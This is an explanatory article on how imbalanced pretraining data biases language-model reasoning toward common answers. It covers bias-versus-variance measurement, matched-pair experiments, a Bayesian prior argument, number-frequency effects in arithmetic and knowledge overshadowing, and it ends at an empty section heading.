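# Reasoning biases that language models inherit from imbalanced training data, and how prompts can counteract them

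## Imbalanced training data and what counts as a reasoning bias

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing, in which some words, facts, problems and solutions appear far more often than others. As a result, when a question resembles something common in the training text but differs in a detail that matters, the model may give the answer to the common version. Researchers have documented such errors in arithmetic, logic and factual comparison. Many have tried to correct them without retraining the model, by changing only the question or the steps around it.

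### How a language model learns

The small pieces, called tokens, may be short words, parts of longer ones, or punctuation marks. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability next time. This process repeats for trillions of tokens. Nobody marks statements as true or methods as sound, so the model learns facts and ways of solving problems only to the extent that they help it predict tokens.

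In post-training, developers train the pretrained model further on examples of good answers and on feedback from people or automatic checks. This turns a predictor of web text into something that follows instructions, and it uses much less text than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the smaller version of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data, was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in an intermediate stage and 45 billion in post-training. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, conjectured from this kind of disproportion that next-word prediction shapes a model's basic character more than later training does. But token counts don't measure influence, and the stages have become harder to tell apart. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the intermediate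 stage already includes written-out reasoning for mathematics and code.

The reasoning a model writes before its answer is called a chain of thought. Users can often get one by asking. Developers train reasoning models to write long ones unprompted, usually through reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that end well. Most leading models now work this way. The model still predicts this text token by token, so the training data can influence every step. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) reports that in three of four tasks, the steps relied more on memorised patterns when the input was unfamiliar. On those inputs, the wrong steps often followed a frequent pattern that did not fit.

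### Four levels of imbalance

Training imbalance means large differences in how often words, facts, problem types or solutions occur in a model's training data. Suppose that a model learns from nothing but 1,000 pages of school exercises, with these (invented) counts:

| Level | Common item | Count | Rare item | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | "30" | 900 | "29" | 60 |
| Facts | Length of the Nile | 400 | Length of the Lena | 5 |
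| Problem types | Find the sale price from the full price | 190 | Find the full price from the sale price | 10 |
| Solution methods, for finding a sale price | Work out the discount, then subtract it | 150 | Multiply once by the fraction that remains | 40 |

Real training data can be more lopsided than this. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted country names in the open corpus behind OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same family, and found 441 million mentions of China and 6.8 million of Luxembourg. Problem types vary in frequency about as much. People in online forums often hide spoilers with a cipher that shifts every letter thirteen places along the alphabet. McCoy and colleagues estimated that this cipher is about 60 times more common in internet text than the same cipher with a shift of two.

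At any of these levels, a few items are very frequent, while the great majority are rare and form what statisticians call a long tail. Wikidata, a public database of facts, follows this pattern. In a random sample of its entries from *Beyond Questions* (2026), 62% had fewer than 20 recorded statements, and only 5% had 50 or more.

Rarity in the training data does not by itself make a model fail. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which 99.9% of the pretraining problems used one narrative setting and 0.1% used another, with the same underlying arithmetic in both. Skill transferred strongly to the rare setting, even when post-training included few or no problems in that setting. Failure is more likely when the rare case needs something different from the common one.

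### Telling a reasoning bias from other errors

A coat costs £80 after a 20% discount, and a model is asked for the original price, which is £100. In the invented corpus, a much more common exercise gives the full price and asks for the sale price, and the usual solution subtracts 20% of the given price. Applying that method here gives £64, which must be wrong because the original price can't be lower than the sale price. A model that tends to answer £64 has a reasoning bias, which is a systematic pull toward certain answers or methods for reasons that have no bearing on which answer is correct. In this case, the reason is how often each type of exercise appears in the corpus.

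"Systematic" is what separates a bias from random error. Imagine two models that each answer the coat question 100 times and get it right 30 times. The first says £64 in the other 70 runs, while the second scatters its 70 wrong answers over dozens of different amounts. Their accuracy is identical, but taking the most frequent answer rescues the second model and leaves the first one wrong. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, made this distinction measurable by putting the same question to a model at least 30 times in most of their experiments and splitting its error into two parts:

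error = bias² + variance

Bias here is the consistent part of a model's error, its tendency to give one particular wrong answer, and variance is the inconsistent part. Variance divided by total error ranges from 0, when the model always makes the same mistake, to 1, when its mistakes have no pattern.

Both parts occur in practice. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) drew 20 answers per question on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. The wrong answers clustered on a single option more than chance would predict, and the clustering was stronger in larger models. Hägele and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen3 family erred more consistently on easy questions but less consistently on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. The two studies measured consistency differently, so their results need not conflict. Consistency is only a first test for a reasoning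 bias, because a model that has learned a wrong length for the Lena River will repeat it every time without any fault in its reasoning.

Missing knowledge, as distinct from bias, also becomes more common toward the long tail. In *Beyond Questions*, GPT-5.4 produced 24% of the recorded facts about obscure entities and 39% of those about the best-documented ones. To isolate bias, an experimenter has to show that the model had the knowledge and answered against it. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) did this with ten models of up to 32 billion parameters. Each model was asked which of two rivers was longer or which of two buildings was taller, and separately asked for the lengths and heights. Ranking the pairs by the model's own figures was clearly more accurate than its direct answers. For the smallest models, a simple formula that used only fame,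 word associations and the order of the names predicted the direct answers better than the model's own figures did.

Imbalanced training text can also cause social prejudice, such as assuming that a nurse is a woman. People object to this prejudice because of how the model treats groups of people, and they can object even when no single answer is correct. Calling a model's error a reasoning bias requires an independent standard of correctness, such as a measurement, a proof or a rule of logic.

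The definition also does not specify a cause. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) traces the cognitive biases of language models to their pretraining data, their architecture, and post-training on the judgements of people who are themselves biased. Training imbalance is a property of the pretraining data. In the experiments of Lehmann and colleagues, the order in which the question named the two candidates had the strongest effect, and Song and colleagues attribute part of this kind of effect to architecture.

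### When an accurate record misleads

Imbalance in training data is often an accurate record of what people write about, rather than a defect that better curation would remove. Across 215 countries and territories, Chan and colleagues found that the number of mentions rises with land area (a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so assuming that the more frequently mentioned country is larger is a decent rule. But the rule gives the wrong answer for France and Brazil. The corpus contains 211.5 million mentions of France and 67.3 million of Brazil, yet Brazil has about fifteen times the area. The rule would fail here even if every sentence containing those mentions were true.

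Deleting falsehoods from the corpus would therefore not help. Teaching a model to ignore fame altogether would not help either, because fame is informative on average. Lehmann and colleagues point out that people remember Mount Everest because it is the tallest mountain. The error is using a general tendency to answer a particular question when better information, here the two areas, is available.

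### Matched pairs

If more famous things are usually also larger, a model that compares sizes and a model that compares fame will give mostly the same answers. Researchers distinguish the two using matched pairs. Each pair contains two versions of a problem that differ in only one feature, so any difference in the answers must come from that feature.

McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, and it correctly answered 622.4. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The two calculations take the same steps with numbers of similar size, but the first converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and the second has no common use. GPT-4 was also less accurate on the rare version across a larger set of inputs. The model is long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current models, but the design is still useful. The coat question,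 by contrast, would be a poor comparison for an ordinary sale-price question. Working backwards through a percentage is harder for people too, so a gap in accuracy might reflect difficulty rather than frequency.

The more recent *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) changes only the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, making them more or less famous as measured by views of their Wikipedia pages. It reports large swings in accuracy. In one case, a model chose the better-known Marguerite of Valois over the correct answer, Marie de' Medici.

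Comparison pairs need balancing when several features could affect a model's answers. Lehmann and colleagues scored each comparison on four yes-or-no features, including whether the larger item was also the more famous one and whether the model's own figures put the two in the right order. They then sampled equally from all sixteen combinations, so that the effect of one measured feature would not be mistaken for the effect of another. In this balanced sample, models were still roughly 10 to 25% more likely to answer correctly when the larger item was the more famous one.

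A matched pair can show that a feature changes a model's answer, but researchers need access to the training data to show that the data are the reason. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted how often 2,000 names appeared in Olmo 3's 7.4 trillion tokens of training data, then asked the larger Olmo model which of two names was more popular. The model's rankings had an average correlation of 0.80 with the counts. That figure is inflated because the sample consisted of the most and least frequent names, and among the rarest names alone the correlation fell to 0.31.

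Chan and colleagues trained small models on text chosen so that every country appeared about equally often, and the early preference for frequently mentioned countries became much weaker. Some of the change may come from a shift in subject matter, since balancing the mentions required different texts.

A high score on familiar problems is therefore weak evidence of how a model reached its answers. In the comparisons of Lehmann and colleagues, models were almost always right when their direct answer agreed with both their own figures and the formula based on fame, word associations and the order of the names. In those cases, nobody can tell whether the model used the figures or the superficial cues. Researchers can distinguish the two only by changing the problem. *ReverseMath* (2026) inverts mathematics problems so that a former given becomes the unknown, and models sometimes still return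 the original answer. One model worked out the correct result, −1, wrote that a length cannot be negative, and then used false arithmetic to reach 20, the answer to the original problem. Such repeats were more frequent on older problem sets, which is consistent with the models having seen those problems in training but does not prove it. Experiments that alter one detail of a well-known riddle use the same logic.

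A model can get the right answer and still show a reasoning bias if it uses a long method out of habit when a shortcut exists. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) therefore counts the steps in a solution as well as checking its result, but it uses only six problems with a shortcut and six that need a longer method.

### Changing the prompt and leaving the model alone

Some remedies change the model by rebalancing its training data or retraining it. A prompt-level method keeps the weights fixed and changes the input or how calls to the model are organised. It can be as small as a sentence that warns of a likely mistake, or it can be a scaffold, which is a fixed procedure that uses several model calls, sometimes with other software, to produce one answer.

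For many users, prompting is the only practical way to counteract these biases. Developers of closed models let customers send and receive text but do not release the weights. Some sell a limited form of further training, but customers still cannot inspect or rebalance the original training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists training data among the subjects on which companies disclose least. Many developers who release weights do not release the training data, which is why Mozafari and colleagues restricted their study to Olmo.

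A prompt-level method can also do harm. The popular answer is often right, so a blanket instruction to avoid it would replace one bias with another. Many questions also have no single right answer. For these, a model needs generative flexibility, the ability to produce varied, suitable and uncommon answers. A model that repeatedly names villains Elara makes no reasoning error, but it is less useful to a writer who wants a choice of names.

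A model that leaves out valid answers may be unable to reach them, or it may just not give them by default. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) tests this with logic puzzles that have between two and six valid solutions. Each solution has an extra clue that rules out all the others. If a model finds a solution when given its clue but never gives that solution without the clue, it was able to reach it all along.

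## Why a text predictor leans toward common answers

Probability theory suggests why a model might keep giving a common answer even when it can reach a rare one. A system that learns which text is likely should lean toward answers that are common in text when it is unsure, even if the question has exactly one right answer.

### The argument from Bayes' rule

Suppose that a model outputs whichever answer is most probable given the question. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, breaks that probability into parts:

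P(answer | question) = P(question | answer) × P(answer) ÷ P(question)

The vertical bar means "given". P(question) is the same for every candidate answer, so it has no effect on which one comes out on top. That leaves a product of two numbers:

P(answer | question) ∝ fit × prior

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The fit, P(question | answer), measures how well an answer matches the details of the question. The prior, P(answer), is the probability a model gives an answer before it uses those details, and it tends to be higher for answers common in the training data.

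An answer's prior can matter even when only one answer is correct. If a model estimated fit perfectly, every wrong answer would have a fit of zero, and multiplying by its prior would still give zero. But McCoy and colleagues, who applied this argument to language models in 2023, point out that a model's estimates of fit are unlikely to be perfect. When a wrong answer gets a fit above zero, its prior affects how likely the model is to produce it.

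In an invented example, a model has to count a list of 29 letters. The number 30 is four times as common as 29 in its training data, and no other number is a plausible answer.

| Quality of the count | Answer | Fit | Relative prior | Fit × prior | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 29 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 29% |
| Poor | 30 | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 | 71% |
| Good | 29 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.98 | 96% |
| Good | 30 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.04 | 4% |

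Each probability is the product divided by the sum of the two products. When the count is poor, 29 still fits the list better, but 30 gets the higher probability because it is so much more common. If the list had 30 letters and the two fits were swapped, equally poor counting would give the correct answer a probability of 87%. Many experiments also set the model to output its most probable answer every time, so a 71% probability for 30 makes it wrong every time.

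Processing the question better shrinks the bias but doesn't remove the prior. When the count is good, 29 is by far the more likely answer. But the fourfold difference in frequency still roughly quadruples the chance of answering 30, which would be about 1% if both numbers were equally common.

GPT-4's real results on this task were even more lopsided. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) reports that the model counted letters correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29.

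Frequency also affects the fit. A model has seen few examples of a rare task, so its estimates of fit are noisier, which moves the task from the lower half of the table toward the upper half. The same can happen with a question that contains rare words. McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that accuracy would fall when the answer, the task or the question is rare. They expected the effect of a rare question to be weaker and less reliable because neural networks usually cope with new examples of a familiar task.

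Ku and colleagues make their argument at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level, which describes the problem a system solves rather than the mechanism that solves it. Such a description can predict the behaviour of a system that only roughly approximates Bayes' rule, so the argument doesn't require a model to calculate a fit and a prior and then multiply them.

### A prior inside the model

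More recent work suggests that models do contain something like a separate prior. The last step in predicting a token multiplies the model's final internal state, a long list of numbers, by a matrix to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, examined this step in four model families: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia. In each, they found a single direction in the space of internal states that closely reproduces how often each token occurs in a large text collection. This allowed them to split any prediction into two factors:

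P(token | context) ∝ (frequency of the token)^λ × fit to the context

The exponent λ measures how heavily the model relies on frequency. The prior has full weight at λ = 1 and none at λ = 0. With λ = 0.5, the fourfold advantage of 30 in the poor count above would shrink to twofold, and 30 would be slightly more likely than 29, at 55%. At λ = 0, 29 would be more likely, at about 63%.

Across 200 Wikipedia passages, the exponent λ started high and fell quickly as the text went on. It stayed high when the researchers shuffled the tokens, and jumped back up when they switched to a different article partway through, so it depends on how much information the context provides, not just on its length. Larger models generally had lower values, and reasoning models had lower values than their base models. Artificially lowering λ improved a small Llama model's score on GSM8K, a set of school math word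 problems, while raising it made the score worse.

This fits the idea that better use of the question shrinks the bias, though in Llama 3.1 70B the exponent λ fell below zero once there was enough context, which means the model was penalizing common tokens. A large model can apparently cancel this kind of prior. But λ covers only the frequency of individual tokens, so it doesn't capture the high prior that a famous quotation made of ordinary words can have.

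### Rare answers, rare tasks and rare questions

McCoy and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They called the effects "embers of autoregression". Autoregression means predicting each piece of text from what precedes it. Most of their eleven tasks have a simple procedure that works equally well on any input. For example, someone who can decode one message by shifting its letters back thirteen places can decode any other message in that cipher, however odd its content.

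To vary how probable the answer was, the researchers started with 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made a second set by replacing some words with grammatical but unlikely ones, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", and then a third, nonsensical set by shuffling the words. They put sentences from each set into a cipher or reversed their word order, and GPT-4 had to recover the originals. To vary the task, they paired a common operation with a rare one of similar complexity.

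| What varied | GPT-4's task | Accuracy, common version | Accuracy, rare version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Decode a thirteen-place cipher | 51% | 13% |
| Answer | Restore a reversed sentence | 97% | 53% |
| Answer | Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Task | Multiply by 9/5 and add 32, or by 7/5 and add 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Task | Join the first letters of words, or the second letters | 76% | 3% |
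| Task | Sort words alphabetically, or in reverse | 80% | 32% |
| Question | Encode a sentence in the thirteen-place cipher | 21% | 11% |
| Question | Give a public figure's date of birth | 99% | 23% |

The two formulas are the Celsius conversion and the arbitrary formula paired with it earlier. The researchers tested both on the same inputs, so the correct outputs differed. When they matched the outputs instead, accuracy was 44% on the Celsius conversion and 0% on the arbitrary formula.

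The cipher results show that a model's skill can be narrow. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. Explanations of ciphers often use a shift of one, and Julius Caesar famously used three. GPT-4 decoded less than 3% of messages with each of the 22 uncommon shifts.

In another test, the researchers changed one word of an ordinary sentence to a similar but implausible one, so that names were "chanted" for security reasons, or people were building a bridge of their "owl". Both models gave the ordinary sentence more often than the altered one, which was the correct answer. When GPT-4 could decode almost nothing, as with a shift of ten, it often produced well-known quotations. It decoded one message about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. The Bayesian argument predicts this, because when every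 answer fits about equally well, the prior alone determines which is most probable.

Rare questions had much less effect, as predicted. GPT-4 showed no significant difference between rare and common questions when reversing sentences, writing Pig Latin or forming acronyms. Dates of birth are an exception because nobody can work one out from a name, so the model has to have learned it.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues extended the tests to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024). Most of the pattern held, but the rarity of the answer made no significant difference to Claude 3's accuracy on acronyms, and Llama 3 did only slightly better on the Celsius formula than on the arbitrary one. Gemini 1.0 couldn't decode the ciphers at all, so its accuracy couldn't fall any further. Claude 3 handled some rare shifts well, which suggests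 a more general method, but its accuracy still peaked at a shift of thirteen.

All five models are now obsolete, but the direction of the effects has held up better than their size. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the ciphers, but it still did better on common tasks and on problems with common answers. In a follow-up study of o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, the group still found traces of the same pattern.

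### Number frequency and arithmetic

GPT-4's training data are secret, so McCoy and colleagues had to estimate frequencies from other internet text. Models with public training data allow a more direct test, and numbers are convenient for this because researchers can count them easily. According to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), small whole numbers, round numbers and common dates dominate pretraining text, while long numbers are scarce.

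Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and two smaller relatives. All three learned from the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text. The researchers counted how often each number occurred there, then asked the models to multiply or add numbers below 100 and numbers up to 50. Their main measure was a performance gap:

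gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of multiplications right, and the accuracy gap between frequent and less frequent numbers was 78 percentage points. It was over 20 points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23. Addition was easier, with 88% correct and a gap of 17 points. Converting decades to years, which only means adding a zero, showed no gap once the prompt contained eight examples. This narrowing would follow from the Bayesian argument if easier operations produce a sharper fit. Even the less frequent numbers occurred millions of times in the training data.

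However, these results mostly concern numbers in the question, so they are better evidence about the fit than about the prior. Razeghi and colleagues also make no causal claim. Small and round numbers are common and also easier to multiply, and the study doesn't fully separate the two effects.

Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, came closer to isolating the prior by looking at the digits of the answer. In many natural collections of numbers, the first digit follows Benford's law:

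P(first digit is d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

This makes 1 the first digit about 30% of the time and 9 less than 5%. Shao and colleagues found a similar skew toward small digits in Olmo-mix-1124, the public pretraining text for OLMo 2. They then built seven sets of arithmetic problems whose correct answers contained each digit from 0 to 9 equally often, so an unbiased model's answers would not skew toward small digits.

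Six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families overproduced small digits. In Mistral 7B's answers, 1 often made up over 12% of the digits, compared with the 10% expected if all digits were equally common. The skew was stronger in the first wrong digit of each incorrect answer, where it closely followed Benford's law. This is the pattern to expect if the prior matters most when the model is unsure. Switching off a small number of neurons that favoured particular digits corrected some of the errors. This is evidence that the preference causes mistakes, but it doesn't prove that the preference came from the training text. The models were trained on other, undisclosed collections, which may not have the same skew.

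### Tracing an error to a single token

A final answer may depend on hundreds of earlier tokens, any of which could be the first error. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* describes a way to find that first error, using a 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 and a searchable copy of Dolma, an open corpus.

The method starts with the first faulty step in a chain of thought. For each token in that step, the researchers take the model's 20 most probable tokens at that point. They look up how often each of the 20 follows the same preceding words in the corpus, and calculate the rank correlation between those counts and the model's probabilities. A high correlation means the model's ranking closely matched the ranking by corpus frequency. The researchers calculate two more scores in the same way, for associations with influential words in the question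 and in the reasoning so far. They treat the source with the highest score as dominant.

In one problem, the model had to count how often the fruit "pitanga" appeared in a list. It went through the list item by item, then wrongly wrote that the word was "appearing 5 times". The immediately preceding words scored 0.81, compared with 0.03 for the words of the question. The phrase "appearing 5" is common in the corpus, and the model seems to have continued the phrase instead of using its own count.

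The immediately preceding words were the most common source of wrong tokens in every task, accounting for 44% to 67% of them. Following the corpus wasn't always harmful. On familiar problems, but not on unfamiliar ones, the scores were higher in correct steps than in wrong ones. A prior should behave this way, because it helps when the common continuation is right.

The method is more useful for deciding where to look than for proving a cause. The highest-scoring token in a faulty step was a wrong token 31% of the time, compared with 14% for a random choice. One AI model identified the faulty steps and another the wrong tokens, so some of the labels are probably mistaken. A source is called "dominant" only because it scored higher than the other two. The researchers also name Dolma as OLMo 2's pretraining data, while Shao and colleagues name Olmo-mix-1124. If Shao and colleagues are right,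 the counts only approximate those in the model's actual pretraining data.

The same study reports large drops in accuracy on rarer versions of its tasks, from 82% to 26% for mathematical word problems. These drops are weak evidence that frequency affects accuracy, because the researchers made the problems rarer by using longer numbers, decimals or binary notation, all of which could also make the arithmetic harder. When the model reasoned step by step about capitalising book titles, it did better on the rare version, getting 53% right compared with 27% on the common one.

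### Difficulty, tokenization and practice

Common problems tend to be easier, so difficulty is the most obvious alternative explanation. McCoy and colleagues tested it in several ways. For counting, they compared accuracy on numbers at least twice as frequent as a close neighbour with accuracy on the numbers one or two places away. The numbers in both groups had the same average size, but the models did much better on the frequent ones. For sorting, they checked whether reverse order is harder in itself. Internet text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions, with 82% and 80% correct.

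The thirteen-place cipher is an even better control because encoding and decoding are the same operation. The alphabet has 26 letters, so shifting by thirteen twice returns every letter to where it began. Yet GPT-4 got 51% right when the output was ordinary English and 21% when it was cipher text. Cipher text is a less probable output than English, which can explain the gap even though the operation is equally difficult in both directions.

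Tokenization, the way software cuts text into tokens, is a more serious alternative explanation in arithmetic. GPT models process long numbers in chunks of several digits, and the chunks of two numbers may not line up for addition. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that the accuracy of GPT models on addition rises and falls regularly with the length of the numbers, and attributes the resulting errors to this misalignment. Frequency in the training data would not produce such a regular cycle. But misalignment probably doesn't explain the results of Razeghi and colleagues, because the numbers in their questions had at most two digits.

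McCoy and colleagues replaced each word with one that had the same number of letters and tokens. They also gave both models a spelling test of 1,000 single-token words. Each scored above 99%, so the models' failures on letter-based tasks don't come simply from not knowing how the words are spelled. The researchers also generally accounted for input and output length in their statistical analyses.

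A related explanation concerns embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside a model. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) could read the value of a number from its embedding almost perfectly. The small remaining differences in precision accounted for a large share of errors in elementary arithmetic, and correcting the embeddings reduced those errors. Imprecise embeddings may be one way that frequency causes errors, since a model could learn less precise embeddings for numbers it has seen less often.

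Practice is the hardest to separate, because a model has by definition practised frequent tasks more. The gaps between common and rare tasks may therefore come entirely from better estimates of fit, with no pull toward common answers. Holding the task constant and changing only the answer removes most of this problem. Some of it remains, since a model has probably seen common words in cipher more often than rare ones, and may have memorised them. But lack of practice alone could explain only why rare answers produce more errors, not why "owl" turns into "own" or why wrong digits are disproportionately small. Those results are the clearest evidence of a reasoning bias, since a forgotten date of birth is missing knowledge and a failure on an unfamiliar cipher may just be a lack of skill.

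The Bayesian argument has a gap that none of these controls can fill. It starts from the fit and the prior after training, and assumes that the model has learned rare patterns less precisely. But during training, a frequent pattern can also suppress a less frequent one that shares most of its wording, an effect called overshadowing. The model may then favor the more frequent pattern even when the other is not especially rare.

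## How frequent patterns suppress rare ones during training

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that, when asked to name a famous singer in North Korea, answers "Kim Jong Un". Kim, the country's leader, is famous and lives in North Korea, but he is not a singer.

On their account, the error begins with shared wording. Sentences about famous North Koreans contain phrases such as "a famous … in North Korea is", and presumably far more of them are about politicians than singers. During training, a model can predict most of these sentences correctly by linking the shared words to Kim Jong Un. Few sentences show that "singer" should change the answer, so the model may learn this poorly. When a question then contains "singer", the model treats the word almost as if it were missing and gives the more common answer, Kim Jong Un.

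In Bayes' rule, the word "singer" should make Kim a poor fit. If the model ignores the word, Kim fits the question about as well as any singer does, and the prior determines the answer. This can happen even when the data contain a fair number of sentences about singers, because the effect depends on how much more often the competing pattern occurs.

### Measuring the effect

Suppose that m training statements follow the common pattern and n follow the rare one. Zhang and colleagues define these ratios:

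P = m ÷ n

L = (shared tokens + distinguishing tokens) ÷ distinguishing tokens

R = HR ÷ RR

P is the relative popularity of the common pattern. L, the relative length, measures how much of the question the two patterns share. The North Korea question has six shared tokens and one distinguishing token, "singer", so L is 7.

The relative hallucination rate, R, is HR divided by RR, where a hallucination is a fluent but false statement. HR is how often the model gives the common answer to the rare question, where that answer is wrong. RR is how often it gives the same answer to the common question, where that answer is right. If a model names Kim 90% of the time when the question is about a politician and 45% of the time when it is about a singer, R is 0.5. At R = 1, the word that distinguishes the two questions has no effect on how often the model gives the common answer. A model that never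 learned the common pattern would also have a low HR, so dividing by RR keeps it from appearing resistant to the error.

The main result is a logarithmic law:

R(P) = α log(P ÷ Pc)

Here α sets how steeply errors rise, and Pc is the ratio at which the predicted R is zero. With illustrative values of α = 0.4 and Pc = 1, and logarithms to base 10:

R(10) = 0.4 × log₁₀(10) = 0.4

R(100) = 0.4 × log₁₀(100) = 0.8

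Each tenfold rise in P adds 0.4, so going from 10 to 100 common statements per rare one does as much damage as going from 1 to 10. Zhang and colleagues fitted equations of the same form to L and to model size.

### Evidence from controlled training

Natural text expresses the same fact in too many ways to count exactly, so Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on sequences of randomly chosen tokens. In separate experiments, they varied P (from 2:1 to 100:1), L and model size, holding the other two constant each time. R rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of each.

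They then fine-tuned existing models (trained them a little further) on seven tasks built largely from invented facts. In one set for a location task, five unrelated events all had the answer "Dubai" and a sixth had the answer "Istanbul". Each set contained one rare statement, and raising P only added more common ones. Errors on the rare statement rose with P even though it appeared just as often, so rarity alone does not explain the increase, which points to suppression by the common statements.

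The logical task comes closest to a reasoning bias. In the common version, event A happened before event B and B happened before C, and the model has to say which event came first. The rare version replaces "before" with "after", which changes the answer from A to C. The prompt contains everything the model needs, so missing knowledge can't explain an answer of A in the rare version. Across all the tasks, the law fitted to random tokens predicted R with an average error of 8.0% of the observed value.

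More detailed figures come from an earlier paper by much of the same group. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, reported these values of R for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2:

| Task | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When an event happened | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| Where an event happened | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
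| Questions with "not" | 72.7% | 76.8% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Random tokens | 78.5% | 86.2% | 96.3% | 100.0% |

In the third task, a single short word separates the rare pattern from the common one, and R was already high at 10:1. That fits the prediction that overshadowing grows with L, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

The 2024 paper also looks for overshadowing in OLMo 7B, whose training corpus is public. When asked "Who was not a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity", the model named Albert Einstein, though most other names would have been correct. The affirmative pattern occurred 11,365 times in the corpus and the negated one 7,265 times, so the less frequent pattern was still common. But the paper lists only five such prompts and gives no error rate. One of them asked for female AI scientists, and the model named two men. The more frequent pattern occurred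 431 times in the corpus and the other never did. A pattern that never occurs can't be suppressed, so the model may have lacked the knowledge.

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, ran a better test of cause and effect on more recent models. They invented 50 pairs of people who had several facts in common, then continued training three existing models on text that linked one shared fact to one person more often than to the other. As this imbalance grew, all three models showed a stronger preference for the person linked to the fact more often. The size of the effect varied almost tenfold between models, with the preference score rising from 0.03 to 0.23 in Qwen2.5, from 0.00 to 0.06 in Llama 3.2 and from 0.01 to 0.56 in Ministral 3. The researchers retrained only the last four layers, so the result doesn't show how strong the effect would be in ordinary pretraining.

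Their work also suggests that a strong association causes an error when it outweighs the detail that should settle the question. One question asks whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with an act called the All-Stars. Both recorded for the label and only Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model chose Clapton. Tong and colleagues suggest that it links the label more strongly to him. In a larger set of questions, however, such lopsided links were about as strong when the model was right as when it was wrong. But two keywords in a question favoured opposite answers more often when the model was wrong (19.3% of keyword pairs) than when it was right (13.7%).

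### Where the law breaks down

R has a practical upper limit, even though the logarithm can grow indefinitely. With the illustrative constants above, the law gives R = 1.2 at a ratio of 1,000:1. For that to happen, the model would have to give the common answer more often to the rare question than to the question it correctly answers, which overshadowing would not cause.

In the published figures, the gains in R shrink before R reaches this limit. Under a logarithmic law, every doubling of P should add the same amount to R. In Zhang and colleagues' 2024 results on random tokens, going from 50:1 to 100:1 added less than going from 25:1 to 50:1 in eight of nine models. Mistral 7B gained 11.7 percentage points from the first doubling and 0.2 from the second, which brought R to 100%. The law therefore describes moderate ratios reasonably well, but a curve that levels off would describe the whole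 range better. Ratios in real corpora often exceed 100:1.

The datasets are also tiny. The 2025 paper gives the size of its random-token corpus as 19.6 million tokens in one place and 1.96 million in another, while real models train on trillions. Each fine-tuning task used ten sets per ratio, so the result for each value of R depends on only ten rare statements.

Artificial data may also exaggerate the effect. A random token has no meaning outside the few sequences that contain it. In real training data, the word "singer" appears in millions of other sentences, from which a model learns that singers and politicians are different people. Those sentences could keep the rare pattern from being suppressed, even if "singer" hardly ever appears with "North Korea".

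### Whether larger models overshadow more

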